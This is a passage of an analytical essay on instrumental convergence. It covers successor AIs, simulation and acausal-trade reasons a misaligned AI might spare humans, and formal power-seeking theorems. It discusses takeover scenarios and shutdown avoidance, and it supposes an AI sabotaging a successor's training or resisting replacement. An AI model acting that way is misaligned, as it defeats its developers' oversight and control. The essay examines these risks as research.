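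Arbital suggests encrypting the instructions for replication. Natural selection depends on small changes that still produce a working machine. With suitable encryption, changing one bit of the stored instructions scrambles much of the decoded instructions. A machine with that change fails to work instead of working slightly differently, so it has no descendants.

These precautions would use very little of an AI's resources, while a single copy with altered goals could grow into a rival superintelligence. Arbital therefore looks right to reject the idea that an AI would let its copies drift, because accurate copying is a far better policy under almost any goal. Drift would have to come from an AI too careless or too rushed to check its copies.

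Even perfect copies wouldn't always cooperate. If an AI's goal is for its own reward counter to show a high number, an exact copy will have the same goal for its own, separate counter, and the two may fight over resources. The goals of copies that keep learning could also diverge if what they learn can change those goals. An AI could prevent this by keeping its goal separate from the parts of it that learn, but today's language models have no clear boundary between the two.

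### Building a smarter successor

An AI that wants a successor more intelligent than itself can't check it against an original. To create today's advanced systems, developers train a large network until it performs well, but they can't reliably read its goals. An AI that built its successor the same way would have the same problem. Arbital's list of probably convergent strategies includes giving future intelligences compatible goals, but an AI could want to do this without knowing how.

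The economist Joshua Gans argued in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that this problem could restrain a paperclip maximizer. As Thompson summarises the argument, the maximizer might not try to take everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it might fail to control. An AI designed to be good at acquiring resources might keep them for itself, and the maximizer would then make fewer paperclips than if it had never built that AI. Thompson excludes this possibility from his own model by assuming an AI strong enough to control any AI that works for it.

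Peter Salib, who with Simon Goldstein proposed legal rights for AIs, makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People fear that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten them. An AI considering creating something more capable than itself has the same reason for fear, at least until it knows how to pass on its goals.

How much restraint this produces depends on what the AI could achieve alone. Suppose it expects to make *N* paperclips without a successor and *M* with a successor that shares its goal, and that a successor with a different goal would leave it with none. If *q* is the chance that the successor shares its goal, building one is worthwhile when

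$$qM > N.$$

If the successor could make ten times as many paperclips, the AI should build it whenever *q* is above 10%. The threshold would be far lower for a paperclip maximizer that could convert the Earth by itself but needed a successor to go any further. It would be choosing between about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> paperclips and a chance of 10<sup>55</sup>, so it should build the successor at almost any *q* above zero.

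Gans's and Salib's arguments work best for an AI that can get most of what it wants on its own, or one whose utility levels off. If an AI could already secure 90% of the maximum value it could ever get, it would want to be more than 90% sure that a successor would share its goals before creating one.

An AI can also wait. If ten years of research would raise *q* from 50% to 99%, a patient AI with no rivals would do the research first, because that would nearly double its expected number of paperclips. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it next year would have little to lose by gambling now, and so might an AI racing against others. Holding back is therefore condition-dependent for AIs that want as much as possible. It can be their best policy while they can't reliably pass on their goals, are secure without a successor and have time to wait.

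An AI might try to reduce the danger by improving a copy of itself in small steps and testing its behaviour after each one. This would probably be safer than training a new system from nothing, but small risks add up. If each of 1,000 improvements had a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that all of them did would be only about 37%. Comparing several copies would be less useful for detecting a changed goal than for detecting random errors, because all the copies could have acquired the same unwanted goal.

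The problem also restrains only self-improvement that could change the AI's goals. An AI can keep its goals while buying faster chips, writing better tools or running more copies of itself. A million copies working together might achieve much of what a successor would have.

Human developers could still build a more capable AI even if existing AIs preferred not to. An existing AI that expected the new system to have different goals would have reason to interfere with the new system's training or to persuade people to slow down. It might then want the same thing as people who favour slower development for safety, but only until it worked out how to give a successor its own goals.

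## Sparing humans as a hedge against simulations and distant civilisations

An AI that keeps its goal, cares nothing for people and has no use for their work might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. It might be in a simulation whose operators want to see how it treats humans, or a civilisation it will never meet might give it something in return. Either could reward it with matter and energy, which are equally useful to a paperclip maximizer and a diamond maximizer. Because such a reward would be useful for almost any goal, it is a serious candidate for a convergent reason to spare humans. By contrast, curiosity and sympathy influence only the AIs that have them, and ordinary trade lasts only while humans have something to offer.

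### How small a chance would be enough

Suppose that sparing humans costs an AI a fraction *c* of its resources if nobody rewards it, and that the reward, if there is one, is worth a fraction *r* of the same resources. With *p* for the probability of a reward, sparing humans is worthwhile when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,c.$$

An AI that runs on the Sun's energy would lose about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of it by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. If the reward for sparing humans is a thousandth of the AI's resources, leaving the gap is worthwhile when *p*, the probability of getting the reward, is above 4.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about one in 2.2 million. The AI would need very good evidence to put *p* below that.

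The threshold for *p* rises quickly as the AI has to give up more to spare humans. Sparing them during a takeover might mean giving up 1% of everything it hoped for, and *p* would then have to be above 91%. The argument therefore applies mainly to an AI that has already won.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the simulation argument to a message Rolf Nelson posted to an online forum in 2007. Nelson wanted to deter a rogue AI by making it doubt whether its surroundings were real. The blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) presents such a plan as a possible last line of defence, because so much could stop it from working. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence.

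*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2002) discusses a similar case. Dr. Evil is safe in an impregnable battle station when he receives a message from an organisation that never lies. It has made a duplicate of him whose experiences are exactly like his, and it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender, though Elga admits to some discomfort with this conclusion.

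Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that rules like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who bets on a fair coin knows the odds, but Dr. Evil may have no odds to go by. If Weatherson is right, an AI might have no definite value of *p* to put into the inequality. It would still have to act, and a threshold of one in 2.2 million leaves a lot of room for error.

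Matolcsi proposes rewarding the AI instead of threatening it with torture. In this scenario, humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, settle many galaxies and use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the operators check whether it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them. If it does all three, they give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it fails, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

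An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't one of the simulated ones. By sparing humans, it gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains 10 if it isn't. The trade is worthwhile if the probability of being in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold is much higher than one in 2.2 million because 10 planets are far less than a thousandth of what a successful AI could have. The operators would therefore run many simulations for each real case.

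Soares thinks an AI could tell when it had reached the real world. For example, it could set itself problems that take enormous computing power to solve but little to check, and see whether it got the right answers. This seems right about any simulation that present-day developers could run. But a civilisation that controlled whole galaxies could probably fool an AI that had just taken over one planet. Matolcsi suggests that, if necessary, such a civilisation could let life evolve on a physical planet under a sky of fake stars. The rules also require the AI to bind itself before it investigates, so an AI that first builds a much smarter successor to test its surroundings has already failed.

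### Cooperating without contact

The other version of the argument uses decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and doesn't need simulations. The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

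In causal decision theory, an action's value depends only on what it would cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. In evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what you should expect if you learn that you have taken it, and taking one box is good evidence that it is full. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, you can expect $1,000,000*a* from taking one box and $1,000,000(1 − *a*) + $1,000 from taking both, so the theory recommends taking one box if *a* is above 50.05%. Functional decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky developed, also recommends taking one box. Under this theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you.

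Two agents who can't communicate could cooperate in the same way. For example, humans in a distant galaxy might turn 10 of their planets into paperclips if they predicted that a paperclip maximizer elsewhere would spare the people it had defeated. The maximizer would never see those paperclips. But if it can work out that such humans probably exist and can predict it, it should expect more paperclips to exist if it spares its own humans. This is called acausal trade, because neither side's action causes the other's.

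The partners might also be in another branch of reality. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. In some branches, humans may have built an AI that shares their values, and those humans could trade for the survival of people in branches where humans failed to do so.

An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore these offers, since nothing it does can affect another galaxy or branch, but it might accept them if it thought it could be in a simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might work by simulating you, and that you might be the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. An AI that thinks it may be in Matolcsi's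 simulation can likewise reason that sparing humans may cause someone to give it planets.

### Soares's objections

Soares argued against these hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He thinks many people mistake a willingness to cooperate under certain conditions for general friendliness. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes both boxes if the predictor filled them without regard to its choice. It also betrays a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent does. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer spares humans only if somebody will give it something on the condition that it does.

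He considers people who offer to release a misaligned AI from a box in return for half the universe. They would have to know whether the AI would keep its promise. If they only guess that it has a 50% chance of being honest, they will release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one, and the treacherous one would keep the whole universe instead of half. Anyone who understood an AI well enough to make the deal safely could probably build a better one.

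Soares also rejects a plan in which the AI gives humans half the universe and they use some of it to simulate and reward the AI. If they give back 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51%, when it could have kept everything.

Matolcsi accepts these objections but thinks they don't apply to his proposal, because he asks for one planet instead of half the universe, and humans who succeeded without the AI's help would compensate it. The debate is then about whether those humans would have the resources to do so, and whether they would want to.

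### Who would pay

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches should compare what it loses in branches where humans fail with what the survivors give it in branches where humans succeed. The number of simulations does not affect this comparison. If humans succeed in a fraction *q* of branches, the survivors must give the AI at least (1 − *q*)/*q* planets in each of those branches in exchange for one planet in each branch where humans fail.

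| Fraction of branches in which humans succeed | Planets the survivors must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion |
| 1 in 2<sup>75</sup> | About 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

A billion planets would be a small part of one large galaxy, so even very unlikely survivors could give up that many. The last row comes from Soares, who says in a comment on his own essay, quoted in Matolcsi's post, that if humans are 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, survivors who gave up all their matter would struggle to secure a single star for the losers.

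He adds that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of branches. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi may give each possible digit a 10% chance, but the digit is the same in every branch. Success might depend on how hard it is to align an AI, which is also the same in every branch. In that case, humans might fail in nearly every branch that resembles this one.

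Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that quantum chance affects which people are born. If one researcher's existence changes the probability of success by one in ten billion, chance must make at least that much difference, which is far more than one in 2<sup>75</sup>. Soares accepted this for branches that separated 50 years ago, but not for those that separated in the last few years. He also pointed out that civilisations more distantly related to ours would have many more lost civilisations to rescue, and might not choose ours.

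Greenblatt's figure refutes the estimate of 2<sup>75</sup>, but it may not be enough to give an AI reason to spare humans. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If sparing humans delayed the AI by a year and humans survived in fewer than one in five billion branches, the survivors couldn't make up the loss even by giving away everything they had. A month's delay would lower this limit to about one in 60 billion.

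The survivors might also prefer to keep their planets. Matolcsi says his proposal is a bad deal for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, since it gives up 10 planets to save one. He promises to contribute anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. One commenter doubted that such promises mean much, comparing them to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Only a few survivors would have to feel as he does, and halving the chance of payment would only roughly double the threshold.

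Distant civilisations, as well as humans in other branches, might offer an AI something in return for sparing humans. Christiano argued in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that when so little is at stake, even unusual decision-theoretic reasons for cooperation are quite strong, and that humans would gladly give up more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, thought it very likely that somebody with power elsewhere cares about such things, though he wasn't sure all the necessary trades would happen. A commenter on that post estimated a 1% chance of such a trade with humans in other branches and a 5% to 10% chance of one with aliens. The commenter thought the aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, since most kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion contented beings somewhere else.

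### Rewards for doing the opposite

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God because the possible reward is so large. A standard objection is that a different god might reward unbelief. Soares similarly asks why simulators wouldn't reward the AI for pursuing its own goal well, or for making corkscrews.

Some of these rewards wouldn't conflict with sparing humans. The AI could make corkscrews on Mars and leave the Earth alone. Other bidders might still raise the offer needed to secure a planet, but only someone who wanted humans dead, or wanted the Earth in particular, would bid directly against sparing humans.

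If the AI thinks there is a probability *p*<sub>s</sub> of a reward for sparing humans and *p*<sub>k</sub> of an equal reward for killing them, it should spare them roughly when

$$(p_s - p_k)\,r > c.$$

With the same cost and reward as before, the two probabilities need to differ by only 4.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, so 1% and 0.99% would be more than far enough apart. Opposite rewards therefore cancel out only if they are almost exactly equally likely, but an AI that couldn't tell which was more likely would have no reason to favour either one.

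Matolcsi offers a reason to expect a difference. Those most interested in simulating Earth just before an AI takeover are probably its descendants, and descendants who still share human values have at least as much reason to do so as misaligned AIs. This is plausible but speculative. A misaligned AI might run similar simulations to study its rivals, without caring what happened to the people in them. Simulations in which nothing depends on how the AI treats people favour neither choice, so they wouldn't affect the comparison however many there were.

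In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers what the most powerful beings in existence might want. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host" of such beings, which could consist of advanced civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Its members could coordinate by modelling one another's choices. They could also influence places they can't reach by basing what they do in their own territory on how they expect others to behave. A new superintelligence would understand this better than humans do and have a self-interested reason to follow whatever norms the host supported.

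Norms of this kind might favour tolerance, since almost any civilisation could one day meet a stronger one. But Bostrom mainly asks whether humans should build AIs that respect the host's wishes, which might not include human survival. He suggests that the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals. He also describes a case in which most failures to align AI produce the same goal. If the host consisted mainly of AIs with that goal, it might prefer that humans also fail to align their AI.

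### Which AIs would respond

An AI that expected threats would have a reason to make itself ignore them, because simulators would gain nothing by torturing disobedient copies if they learned that it never worked. Soares thinks a well-designed agent would refuse to give in to threats for this reason. Matolcsi accepts that it might, so he wants even an uncooperative AI to be better off than if nobody had simulated it. An AI has no similar reason to make itself ignore offers of planets.

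The reward must also count as a gain by the AI's own standards. An AI that wants paperclips to exist anywhere can benefit from a reward in another galaxy, but one that cares only about nearby paperclips can't. An AI that wants only to survive has no use for 10 planets, but might value a guarantee that nobody will turn it off.

Matolcsi would ask more of that kind of AI. If it handed power to a new AI that shared human values and would protect the old one, the simulators would guarantee the old AI's survival. If it only left people alone, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it didn't cooperate, at most 25%. Suppose that in the real world, giving up power would lower its chance of survival from 100% to 99%. It would then do better by giving up power if it put the chance of being in such a simulation above about 2%. But it might instead plan to conquer the universe, simulate its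 own early life and guarantee safety to every copy. Matolcsi doesn't know which option the AI would prefer.

Some AIs may not take any of this seriously. Humans who are very good at politics often dismiss arguments about simulations, and an AI could be equally practical. It might also have a rule of treating very small probabilities, such as one in 2.2 million, as zero. Greenblatt adds that a busy AI might never get round to something that mattered to it so little.

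Sparing humans as a hedge is best classed as condition-dependent. It could be the best policy for many goals that can use resources elsewhere, including the paperclip maximizer's, but only if the AI has secured control, responds to this kind of reasoning and expects a large enough difference between the rewards for sparing people and for killing them. None of these conditions requires the AI to care about humans. The difference in rewards is the hardest to assess, because nobody has evidence about what simulators or distant civilisations want.

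The second condition might also hold only temporarily. Bostrom notes that some self-interested reasons to follow cosmic norms depend on uncertainty that may later disappear. An AI that had not committed to sparing people could spare them while it investigated, then kill them once it was confident that nobody would reward it for sparing them. Matolcsi's rules therefore require the AI to commit early.

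### What would count as sparing humans

An AI that wanted the reward would look for the way to earn it that used the fewest resources, so Matolcsi varies the reward with how the AI treats humans. Leaving people alone would earn 10 planets, minus a deduction for those killed during the takeover. Improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to would earn up to 10 more. Keeping a small free population would earn only 2, as would killing everybody but running recordings of their brains in a virtual world.

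Here is what a paperclip maximizer would get, in planets, if the recordings took up almost no space:

| What the AI does | If it is in the simulation | If it is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everybody | 0 | 1 |
| Runs recordings of them | 2 | Almost 1 |
| Leaves them on Earth | 10 | 0 |

Recording people is better for the AI than killing them without recording them, at almost any probability that it is in the simulation. Leaving them on Earth is better still only if that probability is above one in nine, or about 11%. An AI that put the probability at 5% would take the Earth and keep the recordings.

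Distant civilisations might not need the AI's cooperation. Soares suggests that they could simulate the lost people themselves, which might take fewer resources than working out what the AI wanted and providing it. He also thinks an AI might store recordings of human brains to sell to aliens it met later. He had argued that surviving civilisations couldn't work out which lost civilisations were real and would waste resources on imaginary ones. After a private discussion with Matolcsi about a bet, he withdrew that part of his case, and he now accepts that an AI unable to tell whether its own civilisation was real or imaginary should still take the deal. He still sees the deal as much like a sale to aliens, and expects that what happened to the people afterwards would probably be strange rather than pleasant.

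Even a reward of the full 10 planets wouldn't protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi expects an AI to kill large numbers of people if this made it more likely to win, because losing some of those planets would matter far less to it than losing the universe.

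## Survival, resources and power under the same test

Trading with humans, consulting them and the other candidate strategies are best only for some goals or only for a while. This would matter little if every strategy failed the same test, so we should also apply it to survival, resources and power. People usually argue that these would help with almost any goal, but human labour would too. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove something stronger about agents whose goals are unknown.

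### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into separate regions. In each region, an agent can take actions that consume resources, produce them or both, and it can use resources from one region in another. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, so technology counts as well as energy and matter. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region, and it chooses the plan with the highest total.

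Suppose humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every one of the agent's best plans still involves taking resources from that region if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to take them without any lasting loss, as when solar panels return the energy used to make them. The resources must also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them.

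An agent that cares a little about that region still takes the resources whenever they would raise its utility elsewhere by more than Δ*u*, which is how much more the agent values the best state the region could be in than the worst.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose the humans' region has eight digits, and the rest of the universe has eight 0s and two 1s. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it can get at most six 1s, by burning four of its own 0s and converting the other four. If it burns the humans' digits, it can convert all eight of its 0s and get ten 1s.

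The humans' region may not be safe either if the agent cares about what happens there. If the agent also wants 1s there, it will burn or convert all but at most one of the 0s. Humans who had arranged the digits in a pattern they valued would lose that pattern in both cases.

An AI indifferent to humans would strip the Earth even if it had far more energy elsewhere, as long as doing so yielded more than it used up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think stripping the Earth would yield more, since each square metre of land receives on the order of 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in living matter.

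This theorem deals with rival policies, because it concerns the agent's best plans and not just useful ones. But the model makes resources attractive by design, because having more never harms the agent, its attempts to take them never go wrong, and only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* mentions an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would only delay the delivery. The theorem also doesn't apply to an AI that can do nothing useful with more resources, such as one that wants 1,000 boxes of paperclips and already has them. It does support the claim that an AI will take resources under most goals that more resources would help it achieve, if taking them is easy and safe.

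The model is less informative about survival because its agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they could represent death only crudely, for example by adding a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a region enters a certain state.

### Counting the outcomes left open

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad explains and criticises. In a simple case, one choice leads to outcome A, while another lets the agent decide later between B and C. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it makes the second choice with probability 2/3. If that choice left ten outcomes open instead of two, the probability would be 10/11.

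The theorem is about shuffling rewards. Any three rewards, say 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six orders. Four of these put the 5 on B or C, so most versions of the goal favour keeping both B and C open. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each.

They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

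$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a possible set of rewards, and *V*\* is the total the agent can collect with the best plan, if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of *k* outcomes and stay there. Its power is then *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 1/2 for one outcome and 10/11 for ten.

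Models of this type usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Staying on leads to many other states, so under most shuffles of the rewards the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that give enough weight to the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one divides outcomes into states. He replaces the shutdown state with 20 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, a network he calls Dreamland, and lets the alternative lead to ten outcomes. A random goal then favours Dreamland with probability 20/30, or 2/3. If real agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what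 they want.

Thorstad is right that a simple count is unreliable. A reasonable fix is to count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about. Twenty ways of counting sheep would then count as roughly one outcome, while an agent that stayed on could fill the world with paperclips, diamonds or hospitals, which most goals would treat as different. Survival probably still leaves more outcomes open than shutdown. But deciding which differences matter to the agent already assumes something about its goals. Survival also loses much of its advantage if the agent can leave behind a successor with the same goal.

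### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were drawn at random. When the agent has *n* options, he counts one as convergent, in a weak sense, if the agent has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing it. This test is much easier to satisfy than Arbital's requirement that at least 90% of goals have their best policy in the same class.

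In his model, the agent gives a value to every complete history of the world, including its own actions. He assumes that every history has the same expected value, that its actual value is as likely to be a given amount above that as below it, and that the values of different histories are independent. So for any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to conquer the world and the other is to dance the Macarena. But he also finds three biases that appear when the agent has more than two options or makes several choices in a row.

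One bias is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or toss a coin between two others. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so it is less likely than a single outcome to be extremely good or bad. If each outcome's value is drawn from the same bell curve, the agent has about a 35% chance of choosing each certain outcome and a 30% chance of choosing the coin toss. Gallow proves that with three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, however much it leaves to luck.

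The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires would make it choose *a*. If it changes them, it gets *a* with altered desires. Otherwise, it gets whichever of the two it now likes better. If these three histories are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, as in the simple case above. (Whether it would be irrational to abandon them is a separate question, which the timing problem raises.)

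By the same arithmetic, the agent favours choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If ten more prizes are coming, it waits with probability 10/11, because today's has only a 1 in 11 chance of being the best.

Gallow denies that these biases make agents likely to pursue survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources in general. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may be unable to predict what it will do afterwards, so enhancement may leave more to chance. The survival of a new and disruptive agent may also leave more to chance.

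He also distinguishes choices that might lead to more choices from those that guarantee them. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, the agent is more likely to play at the start, because playing might lead to more choices. The example is a little artificial because the agent has nothing left to decide once it is safe, whereas an agent that stays alive usually has many decisions left to make.

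Gallow also warns that "more likely than chance" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

A critic objected that Gallow's models contain no action like acquiring resources or technology, which an agent would do to improve its later position. We can't learn what most of the best plans have in common by showing that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred.

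Suppose an agent has ten turns to move along a line of numbered squares and cares only about where it finishes. Each turn, it can move one square in either direction or stay put. It can also spend a turn on an upgrade that lets it move up to 100 squares a turn from then on. Without the upgrade, it can reach only the 21 squares from −10 to 10. If it upgrades on its first turn, it can reach any of the 1,801 squares from −900 to 900. If each of these is equally likely to be its favourite, its best plan has to include the upgrade at least 98.8% of the time. But for any two plans that end on different squares, each is equally likely to be the better one.

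So Gallow's result about pairs of plans is compatible with strong convergence on the upgrade. How strong the convergence is depends on what the upgrade does. If the upgrade only doubled the agent's speed, the agent would need it for 16 of the 37 squares it could reach, or 43%.

Gallow replied that an early action that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, which makes it more likely, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in a realistic case. His paper makes a good case that rationality alone doesn't lead agents to seek resources and technology, and that one also has to assume something about the agent's situation, especially how much these things would increase what it can do. Resources and technology would usually greatly increase what an AI can do if it could build more computers and power stations.

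### Degrees of convergence

Tarsney's definitions take into account what the agent can do after it chooses an option. Each option in his model gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about through its later choices, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The more lotteries the agent can bring about, the more power it has. Tarsney makes fewer assumptions than Gallow about how the agent gets its goal. He assumes that all outcomes have the same chance of being good or bad, that the random draw of the goal doesn't rule out any goal in advance, and that the agent cares about something. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

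He distinguishes three degrees of convergence. If a random agent chooses between two options, and one ranks above the other in power, convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option. It is strict if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolute if it chooses it with probability 1. The degree depends on what "more power" means:

| Why option A gives more power than option B | Degree of convergence |
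|---|---|
| A allows everything B allows and something else | Strict |
| A extends what B allows in every direction, so the agent can do better whatever it wants | Absolute |
| A allows everything B allows and something else, after one swaps some outcomes for others | Weak |
| A extends what B allows in every direction, after such a swap | Strict |

The swaps let Tarsney compare options that give control over different things, but offering more lotteries doesn't always make an option more likely to be chosen. Suppose B gives a 1/2 chance of *x* and a 1/3 chance of *y*. A lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of *x* and a 1/2 chance of *y*, and the other with a 1/6 chance of *x* and a 2/3 chance of *y*. A third outcome has the remaining 1/6 chance in every lottery. Swapping *x* and *y* in B's lottery gives the first of A's lotteries, so A offers a copy of B's lottery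 and one more. But an agent that prefers *x* takes B and an agent that prefers *y* takes A, so each option still has a 50% chance of being chosen.

Survival fits the first row of the table fairly well. An agent that stays alive can usually get the same outcome as if it had died by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second row if they help with every goal. Tarsney admits that all these cases involve some idealisation. For example, doing nothing is equivalent to being dead only if others treat a running AI the same way as one they have shut down.

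Strict convergence may also be only a slight tendency. A strategy that 51% of random agents would choose over the alternative is strictly convergent but falls far short of Arbital's 90%.

Tarsney also proves that some pairs of options have no convergent ranking. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent, where a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

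| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the only good one. Without knowing which type is more common, we can't predict what a random agent will choose. So no ranking that covers every pair of options can be even weakly convergent. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one, which limits what we can predict about an agent whose goal we don't know.

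An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing serves any goal better, so both agents in the table would want it. Power that comes close is nearly as attractive, and he expects most agents to be tempted by it unless they already expect a very good result without it or seeking it would set back their goals badly. But if AIs live in a world of many competing powers, where no one can hope to control everything and trying to would be dangerous, knowing that power is a convergent goal may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

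An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza, and each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent has the power to get what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

### From useful to catastrophic

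An AI might find power useful without seeking it, and might seek it without endangering humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about convergence often run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

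Most people work for money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people don't want to rule it.

Even the claim that something is useful needs more care than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing doesn't always work as that baseline. Sharadin describes a job applicant who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is then his only way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than it would be if he did nothing.

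Comparing the action with not taking it also fails. Suppose the applicant would get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but he would have got it anyway, so by this definition writing to the head doesn't promote his goal.

Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative an action is being compared with. Writing to the head promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean. The claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete without an alternative to compare it with. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor the other main type in the literature supports the alarming version of instrumental convergence.

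His demand for an alternative is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily defeat the convergence thesis. Arbital's definition already compares a strategy with every other policy available to the agent. For an AI that wants 1,000 boxes of paperclips, seizing a continent may be better than doing nothing but worse than ordering some wire. A paperclip maximizer that nobody can stop would do better by seizing the continent than by any policy that leaves the continent alone.

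Comparing whole policies also closes much of the gap between what is useful to an agent and what it will pursue. Robbing a bank would get Thorstad money, but it isn't his best policy once his utility function includes everything he cares about, as it should, including whatever keeps him from robbing banks. The gap between pursuing some power and causing a catastrophe is harder to close. Thorstad points out that an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or want something else enough to outweigh that loss.

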